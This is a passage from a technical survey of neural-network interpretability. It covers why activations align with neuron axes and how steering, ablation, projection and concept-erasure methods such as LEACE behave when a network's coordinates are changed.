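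Changing one component and retraining is a more direct test of what causes alignment. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) does this with small autoencoders whose activation function acts along directions other than the neuron axes. In one example, a layer with 24 neurons has 48 such directions. Bird trained the networks with momentum gradient descent and no normalization, so that nothing else would favour particular axes, then looked for clusters by sweeping a narrow cone through the activation space and counting the activations inside it. The activations clustered around the activation function's directions, or midway between them, rather than around the neuron axes. The layer had no activation function in front of it, so the clusters must have come from training the weights to suit the later layers.

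Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, removed the preferred directions altogether. Ordinary tanh acts on each neuron separately. The *isotropic* version shrinks the whole vector without changing its direction:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖.

Rotating x doesn't change its length, so f(Qx) = Qf(x) for every orthogonal map Q. The two functions give the same result for vectors along a neuron axis and differ only in other directions.

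Bird trained autoencoders with ordinary and isotropic activation functions on CIFAR images, five of each kind, with 18 neurons in the layer of interest. With ordinary tanh, the activations gathered into narrow beams along the neuron axes or along diagonals between them, while with isotropic tanh they stayed spread out. A deeper isotropic network formed some clusters, but these had no consistent relation to the axes. Ordinary and isotropic leaky ReLU differed in the same way. Since leaky ReLU has a very different shape from tanh, the difference probably comes from the symmetry of the functions.

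The evidence is mostly visual. Bird projected the activations onto the planes spanned by pairs of neuron axes and counted the activations close to each plane. With ordinary tanh, the total across planes rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 during training, and Bird takes this to mean that most activations had aligned. But an activation along one axis lies in 17 of the 153 planes, so about 12,000 of the 50,000 training images could produce this total. The beams along diagonals also involve two neurons equally, which shows that the axes shape the representation but that not every cluster has its own neuron.

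Isotropic functions restore the rotational freedom that elementwise functions remove. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, uses this freedom to simplify networks. Bird factors a weight matrix as W = RΛSᵀ, where R and S are orthogonal and Λ is diagonal. Because the activation functions on both sides commute with rotations, Sᵀ can move into the previous weights and R into the next ones. Each neuron then connects to one neuron in the next layer. In an image classifier with 100 neurons in each of these layers, this rewriting changed the outputs by less than 0.001 percent. Deleting the half of the neurons with the weakest connections changed them by only 3 to 4 percent. The neurons respond entirely differently before and after the rewriting, so claims about what a single neuron represents fail the test in such a network.

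### Theories of why axes align

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved that a weak kind of agreement between two networks can force their neurons to match. For ReLU networks, the argument begins with two networks whose values just before the activation function match up to an invertible linear map and a shift, both at one layer and at the next. Call a neuron *used* if some inputs put it above zero and others below, and if the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. The proof then has three steps:

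1. As a used neuron in the first network crosses zero, ReLU switches it on or off, so the next layer's values change slope at that boundary.
2. The next layers also match up to a linear map and a shift, which cannot remove or move a change of slope. The second network's next layer must therefore change slope at the same boundary.
3. It can do so only where one of its own neurons crosses zero. That neuron and the original are both linear functions (plus a constant) that are zero on the same boundary, so one is a multiple of the other.

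The fraction of neurons in a layer that match is then at least m/d, where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the fewest used neurons with which any network of the same architecture could solve the task. If a task requires 300 used neurons and the layer has 400, at least 75 percent must match. Harder tasks should therefore produce more matching neurons.

A second theorem removes the need to assume agreement at every layer. If two networks agree at the last layer up to a linear map and a shift, and neither has redundant neurons, agreement spreads backwards through the earlier layers. The exceptions have probability zero if the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution. Networks that make equal predictions would meet the last-layer condition, by the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. Approximate versions of both results exist, but they contain constants that Yamins and Nayebi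 have not calculated for real networks. They also do not know m for any real task, or whether training tends to find the exceptional cases.

These gaps make the theory hard to test against the results above. The low, flat correlations that Brown and colleagues found may not contradict it, because a network 32 times wider than necessary may have many redundant neurons, in which case m/d is small and the theorem guarantees little. For transformers, the theory predicts matching neurons inside MLP blocks but only linear agreement in the residual stream. It therefore does not explain the small advantage that de Varda and colleagues measured in the stream, though it is consistent with their idea that the stream inherits its axes from MLP neurons.

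Redundant neurons affect angles even more than they affect axes. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) worked out how a broad class of weight changes in networks with one hidden layer can alter the activations without altering the function. All of these changes amount to adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons, or undoing one of these steps. For example, if we add a neuron that the output ignores, and its activations on two inputs are u and v, the dot product between the two activation vectors changes by uv, so their angle generally changes too. In a ReLU network, however, every boundary where the function changes slope must still belong to some neuron. The boundaries are thus better determined than the angles, although a neuron may be active on the opposite side of its boundary if other neurons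 compensate. Choosing the solution with the smallest weights can make the angles unique again.

Two networks can also solve the same task with different functions, and then even the boundaries need not recur. Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They obtained six distinct solutions in two families. The families compute different functions, and the similarities between inputs in one are nearly uncorrelated with those in the other. XOR has only four inputs, so it constrains the function very little. This fits the idea that hard tasks make neurons recur, but it also shows that good performance on a task is not enough to determine the neurons.

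## How ablation, projection and steering behave under a change of coordinates

Researchers often test an idea about a representation by editing activations while the network runs. An editing procedure can depend on the coordinates, just as a description can. The same procedure may therefore make different edits to two equivalent copies of a network and lead to different behaviour.

### Carrying an edit into new coordinates

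A recipe takes a network's activations on some dataset and returns an edit I, a function that replaces each activation h with I(h). Suppose we rewrite the network so that h becomes h′ = Ah + t, then run the whole recipe again, including any averaging or probe fitting, and get the edit I′. The recipe is equivariant under this map if

I′(Ah + t) = A·I(h) + t for every h.

The next layer of the rewritten network undoes the map before it uses the activation. If the equation holds, that layer recovers exactly I(h), so the two edited networks give the same outputs and the recipe's effect on behaviour is invariant under reparametrization. If the equation fails, A⁻¹(I′(Ah + t) − t) is the new edit written in the old coordinates.

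Anyone who knows the change of coordinates A can convert a finished edit to the new coordinates by hand. The criterion matters when A is unknown, as it usually is, because nobody can tell which of the equivalent networks training produced.

The examples below use the two-neuron network again. The factors a and b have activation vectors (1,0) and (0,1), and the shear A = [[1,1],[0,1]] turns these into (1,0) and (1,1). To translate an activation back, we subtract its second coordinate from its first and leave the second unchanged.

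### Adding a vector

When a change of coordinates sends each activation h to Ah + t, the difference v between two average activations becomes Av, because the shift t cancels. Adding Av to Ah + t gives A(h + v) + t, so steering with a difference of means is equivariant under every affine map.

The effect of adding a probe's weights to an activation h can change with the coordinates. If the new coordinates are Ah, a probe with weights w in the old coordinates has weights A⁻ᵀw in the new ones, and adding these to Ah is equivalent to adding (AᵀA)⁻¹w to h. For example, suppose the readout for a is (1,0) in the old coordinates and (1,−1) in the new ones. Adding (1,−1) in the new coordinates is equivalent to adding (2,−1) in the old ones, so an edit meant to add one unit of a adds two units of a and removes one unit of b. The probe's score rises in both coordinate systems because wᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹w is positive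 for every invertible A, so a researcher who checks only that score will think both edits worked.

Many people rescale a steering vector to a fixed length before adding it, which keeps its direction but changes how much of the concept is added. The vector for b has length 1 in the old coordinates and √2 in the new ones, so rescaling it to length 1 in the new copy adds only 0.71 units of b. The vector for a adds the full amount in both copies. A comparison of two concepts "at equal steering strength" can therefore come out differently in two copies of the same network. Orthogonal maps avoid this problem, but the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm also allows an overall change of scale, which changes every amount by the same factor. Stating the steering vector's length as a fraction of the average activation's length corrects for this. For general linear maps, the amount has to be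 stated as a multiple of something that transforms with the vector, such as the original difference between averages.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation replaces an activation with an uninformative value. This value might be zero, the activation's average over a dataset, or the activation from another input chosen at random (resample ablation).

Replacing a whole activation with zero is equivariant under GL(d) because a linear map sends zero to zero. It is not equivariant under shifts, which move zero. In Pythia models, for example, attention and the MLP in each layer receive the same input, and the network adds both outputs to the residual stream. We can therefore add any constant vector to attention's output and subtract it from the MLP's without changing the model's output. Zeroing attention's output then has different effects in the original and shifted models, whereas replacing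 it with its average has the same effect in both.

Whether zeroing a single neuron has the same effect in every equivalent network depends on its activation function. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero, the corresponding neuron outputs zero in every equivalent network. A sigmoid neuron's output s can become 1 − s in an equivalent network, and setting it to zero there is the same as setting it to 1 in the original.

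Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, ran into the same issue with the "logit lens", which reads a prediction off an intermediate layer by treating the outputs of all later layers as zero. They call zero a somewhat arbitrary choice because the network may rely on the average of those outputs as a constant. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's overall token frequencies differed from the final layer's by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. This bias is much lower with their tuned lens, which replaces zero with a learned constant and also applies a learned matrix. Because the tuned lens makes both changes at once, we can't tell how much of the bias came from using zero.

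The choice between zero and mean ablation also matters for outlier coordinates. Belrose and colleagues cite evidence that ablating an outlier direction can drastically harm a language model. If the outlier coordinate is close to 20 on every input, setting it to zero removes a large constant, while replacing it with its mean changes almost nothing. Harm that appears only under zero ablation would show that the network depends on the constant, but not that the coordinate holds information about the input.

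Mean ablation is equivariant under affine maps but not under elementwise nonlinear ones. Suppose a factor is 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half, so its mean is 1. If the map cubes the factor, the mean becomes 4, which corresponds to an original value of about 1.59 instead of 1. Resample ablation is equivariant under any invertible map, provided the replacement comes from the same input in both coordinate systems, because the replacement is the activation of a real input. Activation patching, which swaps in the whole activation of a chosen input, is equivariant for the same reason.

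### Editing single neurons

Zeroing neuron i in the new coordinates subtracts a multiple of column i of A⁻¹ in the old ones. The multiple is the new neuron's value, which is the product of row i of A and the old activation vector. This is the same as zeroing one old neuron only if that row and column each have a single nonzero entry, in the same position. That holds for every neuron only if A is a permutation with scaling. Sweeney proves this for orthogonal A, where only signed permutations turn every neuron ablation into another neuron ablation. Under a dense rotation, deleting the top ten coordinates in one basis becomes a projection that changes nearly all the coordinates in the other.

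Even when the recipe passes, the neuron's number can change, so the instruction has to identify the neuron by what it responds to.

### Projecting out a direction

Suppose we want to remove factor a from the activation (1,1), which should leave (0,1). The usual method is orthogonal projection,

h − v(vᵀh)/(vᵀv),

where v is the activation vector of a. In the old coordinates v is (1,0), and the result is (0,1), as it should be.

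In the transformed copy, the activation is (2,1) and a's vector is still (1,0). Projecting out this vector orthogonally gives (0,1), which is (−1,1) in the original coordinates. The edit has therefore changed the strength of a from 1 to −1 instead of removing it. An input with 3 units of a and 2 of b ends up with −2 units of a. In general, the edit sets the strength of a to minus the strength of b.

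The general formula shows what went wrong. Run in the new coordinates and translated back, the projection is

h − v(vᵀMh)/(vᵀMv), with M = AᵀA.

Projection ablation subtracts the right direction, v, but the amount it subtracts depends on the choice of inner product. After the change of coordinates, the vectors for a and b are not orthogonal, so the dot product with a's vector also includes a contribution from b.

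The remedy is to use each kind of vector in its own role. Let w be a readout vector for a, scaled so that wᵀv = 1, and apply the *oblique projection* I − vwᵀ. It measures how much of the factor is present with w and subtracts that much of v. In new coordinates, v becomes Av and w becomes A⁻ᵀw, so

(I − Av(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ)Ah = Ah − Av(wᵀh) = A(I − vwᵀ)h.

In the transformed copy, v is (1,0) and w is (1,−1). The readout is 2 − 1 = 1. Subtracting (1,0) from (2,1) leaves (1,1), which is (0,1) in the original coordinates.

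Using a probe's weights as v in the orthogonal projection causes the opposite error. The probe's score goes to zero in any coordinates, but the subtracted direction depends on the coordinates. With (1,−1) as the direction, (2,1) becomes (1.5,1.5), which is (0,1.5) in the original coordinates. The projection has removed factor a but also raised b from 1 to 1.5.

Projecting out a probe's weights can also leave the concept readable. In the correlated-noise example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means differed by (3,0) and the best weights were proportional to (1,2). Projecting out (1,2) leaves the means differing by (2.4,−1.2), and a second probe can still classify about 90 percent of inputs correctly. Iterative nullspace projection, an early erasure method, therefore trains a probe, projects out its weights, and repeats.

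Orthogonal projection remains common. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare many ways of finding a concept's direction in image models, including differences of means, probe weights and the covariance patterns that Haufe and colleagues recommended. It measures "collateral damage", the effect of an erasure on a downstream task for images that lack the concept. The weights of a linear support vector machine separated the concepts best, but projecting them out still caused some damage. This may be because projection sets every image's dot product with the direction to zero, which also changes images that lack the concept if their dot product was nonzero.

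Cain describes the general case of this interference, in which an activation is a sum of feature vectors with various strengths. Orthogonal projection removes one feature without changing the strengths of the others, but it subtracts the right amount only if the other active features are orthogonal to that feature or their overlaps with it cancel.

Equivariance does not guarantee that a recipe is correct. Suppose a network's own factors have the vectors (1,0) and (1,1), with coefficients a and b, and its architecture allows only rotations and reflections. Orthogonally projecting out the first vector then gives the same result in every equivalent copy, but it sets a to −b instead of 0.

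### Rotations and partial swaps

Some steering methods rotate an activation towards a concept instead of adding to it, which keeps the activation's length fixed. An orthogonal change of coordinates preserves angles, so rotating by the same angle in the corresponding plane has the same effect. This generally fails for other linear maps. For example, a 90-degree rotation in the old coordinates turns a into b. In the new copy, where a is (1,0) and b is (1,1), a 90-degree rotation from a towards b turns (1,0) into (0,1). In the old coordinates, that result is (−1,1), or b minus a.

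Swapping only part of an activation between inputs has the same weakness as projection. Suppose we want to replace the a-value of the input (1,1) with that of a donor input, (3,2). The result should be (3,1). In the new copy, the two activations are (2,1) and (5,2). If we swap their components along a's vector, we get (5,1), which translates back to (4,1), because the edit has transferred the donor's extra unit of b as if it were a. Using w to measure the difference in a gives the correct result, (3,1).

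Sparse autoencoders rewrite an activation as a sum of many features, with few active at a time. The encoder reads each feature's strength, and the decoder has a separate vector for writing it. Switching off a feature is therefore equivariant under any affine map if the encoder and decoder each transform by their own rule. However, a new autoencoder trained in the new coordinates could find different features, even with ideal training, because its training loss measures squared distance, which only orthogonal maps preserve.

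In the table, "yes" means that rerunning the recipe in the new coordinates gives the same result as converting the original result to those coordinates. The affine column covers any invertible matrix and any shift, and the probes are fitted without a regularization penalty.

| Recipe | Linear | Affine | Orthogonal | Signed permutation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a difference of means | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
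| Add a probe's weights | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add a difference of means rescaled to a set length | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zero one neuron | No | No | No | Yes, with a new number |
| Replace the whole activation with zero | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replace it with the mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replace it with another input's activation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orthogonal projection | No | No | Yes | Yes |
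| Oblique projection, I − vwᵀ | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Oblique projection around the mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation that preserves length | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Swap one neuron between inputs | No | No | No | Yes, with a new number |

The relevant column depends on where the edit takes place. Inside an attention head, the values can be transformed by any invertible matrix without changing the head's output, provided the output weights are adjusted to match, so the effect of an orthogonal projection there depends on the choice of coordinates. In a residual stream that feeds into RMSNorm, orthogonal projection has the same effect under every allowed change of coordinates.

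### The smallest edit that erases a concept

An oblique projection needs a readout vector, and many readout vectors give 1 on v. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses one by finding the smallest edit that prevents every linear probe from detecting a concept.

Take a concept that is either present or absent. Let Δ be the difference between the two class means, μ the overall mean, and Σ the covariance of all the activations. If Δ = 0, no linear probe can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, the probe's average loss is at least what it would be if every activation were replaced by its class mean. With equal means, the probe would then give every input the same score. The paper also proves the converse, so erasing a concept in this sense means making the class means equal.

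An edit r(h) = Ph + b does this exactly when PΔ = 0. Many matrices P qualify, including P = 0, which erases all information about h. LEACE uses the one that minimizes the average squared size of the change, r(h) − h.

We can solve for the change one component at a time. Take any fixed vector c and consider cᵀ(r(h) − h), the change along c. Its average should be zero, since a constant offset would only make the edit larger. It therefore has the form uᵀ(h − μ) for some vector u, and its average square is uᵀΣu. To close the gap between the class means along c, it must satisfy uᵀΔ = −cᵀΔ. Minimizing uᵀΣu under this condition gives a multiple of Σ⁻¹Δ:

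u = −(cᵀΔ) Σ⁻¹Δ / (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ).

The vector c enters only through cᵀΔ, so all the components fit together into one formula:

**r(h) = h − Δ (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ).**

This is an oblique projection around the mean. It subtracts the activation vector Δ, and its readout vector is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, the weights of a least-squares probe. (If Σ is not invertible, the paper uses a pseudoinverse.)

The derivation also explains why the same LEACE edit is the smallest under every inner product. For any inner product matrix M, the squared size of an edit is a sum of its squared components along fixed vectors, with nonnegative weights. LEACE minimizes each squared component separately, so it minimizes the sum whatever the weights are.

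Orthogonal projection moves each activation to the nearest point in the subspace orthogonal to Δ, but erasure only requires the edit to send Δ to zero. The edited activations can lie outside that subspace, so LEACE can change them less. Suppose a and b are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the sheared copy, the activation is (a + b, b). Orthogonal projection turns it into (0, b), an average squared change of 2. LEACE turns it into (b, b), an average squared change of 1. Both edits hide a from every linear probe, but LEACE keeps b's contribution to the first neuron.

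To check that LEACE is equivariant under affine maps, let h′ = Ah + t. Then Δ′ = AΔ, μ′ = Aμ + t and Σ′ = AΣAᵀ, so

Δ′ᵀΣ′⁻¹(h′ − μ′) = ΔᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹A(h − μ) = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ).

The denominator is also unchanged, so r′(h′) = Ah + t − AΔ(…) = A·r(h) + t. The same conclusion follows from optimality under every inner product, because ordinary distance in the new coordinates is the distance defined by M = AᵀA in the old ones.

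LEACE depends on the dataset, though. Suppose a is 0 or 1 with equal probability and b is independent of it. LEACE then sets a to its average, so (1,1) becomes (0.5,1) rather than (0,1). If b is instead higher by 0.5 on average when a is 1, Δ is (1,0.5), and (1,1) becomes (0.5,0.75). The edit changes b as well because it removes the part of b that predicts a.

The guarantee also covers only convex losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still tend to rank inputs with the concept above those without it, even when the class means are equal. For example, suppose a probe's score is always 0 when the concept is absent, but when the concept is present it is 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average 0, yet a random input with the concept outranks a random input without it 90 percent of the time.

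### What the oblique projection changed in practice

The LEACE paper removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. It compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal, which uses an orthogonal projection, and with removing a random subspace of the same dimension. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text.

| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | Orthogonal projection |
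| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Both methods hide the parts of speech from linear probes, so the extra loss under orthogonal projection comes from damage to other information. As *LEACE* notes, an experimenter who used only the orthogonal method would have overestimated how much the models rely on parts of speech. But the orthogonal method also lacked a constant term, so it shifted the average activation, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this shift from the effect of the projection.

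The edits took place just after each normalization step, where the gains make the scale of each coordinate arbitrary. The orthogonal method's losses could therefore change if the same model were stored with different gains, while LEACE's would not. Even LEACE's losses are hard to interpret for Pythia, because a baseline that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.66, lower than those of the edited Pythia models in the table. Editing every layer evidently did more than remove one kind of knowledge from an otherwise working model.

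The choice of erasure method can also change which layer shows the largest effect. In BERT, 20 rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 of the 768 dimensions and damaged predictions most at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11.

### Affine steering and switching

Erasure makes a model unable to tell two classes apart, which is not always the aim. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out that a model unable to distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce more toxic text. They instead look for the smallest affine edit to one class's activations that makes their mean match the other class's, leaving the second class unchanged.

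Of all edits that move the mean of one set of activations to the mean of another, adding the difference of means has the smallest average squared size. Every such edit must equal that difference on average. The average squared size of an edit is the squared length of its average plus its variance around that average, and adding the same vector to every activation makes the variance zero. This holds for every inner product, so the most common steering method has a justification that doesn't depend on coordinates. The justification applies to the full difference, not to a version rescaled to a set length.

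Moving the mean leaves the shape of the cluster unchanged, so a nonlinear classifier may still recognize the original class. Singh and colleagues therefore propose a second method, MiMiC, which also matches the covariances. If Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the source and target classes, it multiplies the centred source activations by

W = Σ₁^(−1/2)(Σ₁^(1/2)Σ₂Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2)Σ₁^(−1/2)

before adding the target mean. This is also the cheapest way to move one Gaussian distribution onto another when cost is squared distance.

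MiMiC is equivariant under orthogonal maps but not under GL(d). Its extra requirement, that covariances match, makes it more thorough but also makes it depend on the coordinates. Many matrices turn one covariance into another, because we can whiten, rotate by any amount and then unwhiten, and the inner product determines which one makes the smallest edit. For example, if Σ₁ is the identity and Σ₂ is diagonal with variances 4 and 1, MiMiC's matrix W doubles the first coordinate. That edit has the matrix [[2,−1],[0,1]] when transported to the sheared copy. MiMiC's formula always produces a symmetric matrix, so running it in the sheared copy gives a different edit.

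*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that orthogonal projection along a unit-length difference of means is a special case of LEACE when activations have mean zero and identity covariance. The paper presents this as a justification of the standard method, but the result also shows what the method assumes. The covariance of real activations can be far from the identity, as it was in Cain's digits network.

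They also derive an edit that switches a concept instead of erasing it. The edit has to reverse the covariance between the activations and the label. The smallest such edit, LEACE-Switch, is LEACE with twice the subtraction:

h − 2Δ (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ).

It is equivariant under affine maps by the same algebra. When the activations are centred and white, it reduces to an ordinary reflection, which other steering methods already use.

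The factor of 2 exchanges the class means only if the classes are equally common. The edit reflects activations around the overall mean, which lies closer to the mean of the larger class. If nine inputs in ten have the concept, their mean moves only a fifth of the way towards the other class, while the mean of the remaining inputs moves 1.8 times the distance between the classes, overshooting its target. Gaintseva and colleagues acknowledge that LEACE-Switch suits only symmetric switches between a concept and its absence. Their more general method, MidSteer, drops this restriction and can turn one concept into another without also doing the reverse. They report that MidSteer switches concepts more reliably than ordinary steering in both language models and image generators.

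### Moving steering vectors between copies of a model

Sweeney tested the transport rule for steering vectors on TinyLlama-1.1B, using random signed permutations of the residual stream. The vectors were for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal, and each was the difference between averages over contrasting texts. Sweeney measured each vector's effect by how much it changed the model's preference for one continuation over another, in log probability per token.

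| Behaviour | Average change in effect after transport | Shared coordinates in the two top-10 lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 0.0000115 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy | 0.0000285 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 0.0000198 | 0.00 |

The steering effects stayed the same to within 0.0001, while the lists of the ten largest coordinates had almost nothing in common. Two random lists of ten from 2,048 coordinates would share 0.05 coordinates on average, so the overlap is no better than chance. Both results follow from the algebra, so the experiment is more a check of the implementation than a discovery. It also shows that a published list of "the top ten steering coordinates" means little without its coordinate system. Lists of important coordinates from an attribution method behaved the same way in four language models. The original and relabelled copies shared none of their top ten coordinates until Sweeney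 mapped the indices back, and then they shared all ten.

If someone moves a steering vector to new coordinates with the right permutation but omits the sign flips, the cosine between the result and the correct vector averages zero over random signs. For a vector spread evenly over 2,048 coordinates, the cosine would typically be about 0.02 in magnitude, so the vector would be nearly useless.

These tests used only signed permutations, under which every recipe in the table passes once the neuron numbers are updated to match the permutation. They therefore provide no evidence about how orthogonal projection or probe weights behave under general linear maps.

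When models differ by more than a relabelling, vectors can be moved between them only approximately. Sweeney fine-tuned several copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, each relabelled at the start by a known signed permutation, and moved sentiment vectors from one copy to another. Vectors moved by matching activations at successive checkpoints and combining the resulting maps had 104 percent of the effect of a freshly extracted vector after 200 training steps, and 81 percent after 1,500. Vectors moved by matching each finished model directly to the shared starting model had 33 and 18 percent, respectively. The original relabelling remained correct throughout, so anyone with a record of it would not have needed to estimate a map.

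Vectors can be copied between ordinary descendants of one model without relabelling the coordinates. A sentiment vector copied unchanged between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version had 69 percent of the effect of one computed afresh in the receiving model when copied one way, and 65 percent the other way. Applying the best-fitting orthogonal map first changed these figures to 78 and 55 percent.

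Models from separate pretraining runs share much less. Sweeney compared Qwen2-0.5B with Qwen2.5-0.5B and found that only 28 of 896 coordinates kept the same partner and sign across three kinds of text. Ten of these had a negative sign. Pushing a coordinate with a negative sign by eight standard deviations in one model, and its partner the opposite way in the other, produced changes in the output scores with an average correlation of 0.185, compared with −0.010 when both were pushed the same way. The signs are therefore real for these pairs, but the low correlation means that even the best-matched coordinates have mostly different effects in the two models.

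## What a successful intervention shows about a direction

Making a model more polite with a steering vector doesn't show that the vector is the model's own direction for politeness, because many different vectors can have the same effect on the outputs, even in fixed coordinates. Reparametrization adds little further doubt, since a vector computed as a difference of means changes along with the network and remains the same edit.

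Suppose an output score is the sum of two neurons' activations. Adding (1,0), (3,−2) or (−2,3) to the activations raises the score by 1 in each case, even though the last two vectors point in nearly opposite directions (their cosine is −0.92). We therefore cannot infer from the rise in the score which of the three vectors, if any, the network uses to represent the concept.

### The null-space argument

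Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that different steering vectors can have the same first-order effect on a language model's outputs. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the d activations at the steered layer. For a small steering strength α, adding αv to the activations changes the scores by about αJv. If v₀ is in the *null space* of J, meaning Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. The null space has d − rank(J) dimensions, so there are infinitely many such vectors whenever the rank of J is below d.

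The proof treats J as a single matrix, but J differs from prompt to prompt, and v₀ has to lie in its null space for every prompt. For example, in the final residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, lengthening the activation h doesn't change the outputs, so h is in the null space, and under the diversity condition the null space contains only h and its multiples. Since h points in different directions for different prompts, no nonzero vector lies in every null space, so the effects on all the scores determine v completely.

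The argument is sounder when it counts measurements. Suppose a researcher tests steering on 100 prompts and measures one number for each, such as how much more likely the model is to say "good" than "bad". Each prompt imposes one linear condition on v, so in a layer with 4,096 neurons, at least 3,996 dimensions of possible changes to v have no first-order effect on any of the 100 numbers. Measuring more prompts and more outputs reduces the number of these dimensions.

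Both versions concern only first-order effects, so vectors that are equivalent at low strength can behave differently at high strength.

### How strong the steering experiments are

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including formality, sentiment and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They computed each steering vector v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and used classifiers to score the generated text. They then compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random orthogonal vector of length 1, on 100 new prompts. They measured the effect of the added vector with Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation. With ten random vectors per trait, the average size of d was between 0.06 and 0.19, and they treat anything below 0.2 as equivalence.

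Adding a vector of length 1 may change v very little. If v has length 10, the addition turns v by less than six degrees. A separate test added orthogonal vectors as long as v and measured the distance between the models' lists of output scores. In Qwen, the added vector moved the scores 85 to 105 percent as far as steering had, and in Llama 54 to 84 percent. This is evidence against equivalence at the level of outputs.

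They draw the opposite conclusion because adding the vector moved the scores less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. In Qwen, it moved them 0.67 to 0.73 times as far. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding a vector of that length, so the ratio would be about 0.71 even if every direction affected the scores equally.

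Another test compared v with the first principal component of the activations on the same prompts. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet Cohen's d between their effects was only 0.19. If the vectors had equal lengths and equal first-order effects, some direction perpendicular to v would have to raise sentiment 1.8 times as strongly as v does. The example with two neurons shows that this is possible, but it may also be that neither vector changed the measured sentiment much. If steering raised the average by only 0.2 standard deviations, a vector with no effect would pass the test. Subtracting the principal component instead of adding it would be a useful control, since its sign is arbitrary. If both versions passed, the test could not distinguish the component from its reverse.

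A small average difference is also weak evidence of equivalence. With 100 independent outputs per condition, the 95 percent interval extends about 0.28 on either side of d, so a measured 0.19 is compatible with a true value of 0.4. Averages can be equal even when the effects on individual prompts differ. In a further test with three kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores, but d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, so greater variance alone would make it smaller.

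They estimated the size of the null space from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts, and found only 57 to 63 substantial dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama. If they used one activation per prompt, the covariance could have had at most 199 dimensions. It also measures where activations normally vary, not which edits affect the outputs, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether the two subspaces coincide. Their conclusion that behaviour alone does not single out a direction is still right, but the counting argument supports it better than these experiments do.

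### Finding vectors that move one concept

Assumptions about the concepts can narrow the choice of vector, but recovering the concepts up to general linear maps is not enough. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, explain why. Suppose the activations are Ac, where c lists the strengths of the concepts and the columns of A are their activation vectors. A method that recovers A only up to an invertible matrix L learns AL. Its k-th vector is

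ALeₖ = Σⱼ Lⱼₖ Aeⱼ,

which moves every concept j for which Lⱼₖ is not zero.

In the two-neuron example, the correct vectors are (1,0) for a and (0,1) for b. The vectors (1,0) and (1,1) reconstruct every activation equally well; for example, (3,2) = 1·(1,0) + 2·(1,1). But steering with (1,1) adds one unit of both a and b. The transformation rule for steering vectors preserves the effect of a vector we already have, but we can't use it to find the vector that moves only b.

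Pairs of texts that differ in a single known concept would settle the matter, but they are expensive to collect. A *sparse shift autoencoder* uses pairs that differ in several unknown concepts. It encodes the difference between the two activations as a list of concept changes and reconstructs the difference from that list. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while limiting the average number of nonzero changes. (In practice it limits the sum of their absolute values, which is easier to optimize.)

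Joshi and colleagues prove that this recovers the concepts' vectors up to permutation and scaling under these assumptions:

- The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The vectors of the concepts that change within pairs are linearly independent. The model may represent many more concepts than it has neurons, because concepts that never change within a pair cancel in the subtraction.
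- The changes in the data span all the concepts that vary.
- For each varying concept, the pairs that leave it fixed include changes to every other varying concept.
- For any set of concepts that change together, the sizes of the changes have a continuous distribution.

The autoencoder must also have one coordinate per varying concept, and the limit must equal the true average number of changes.

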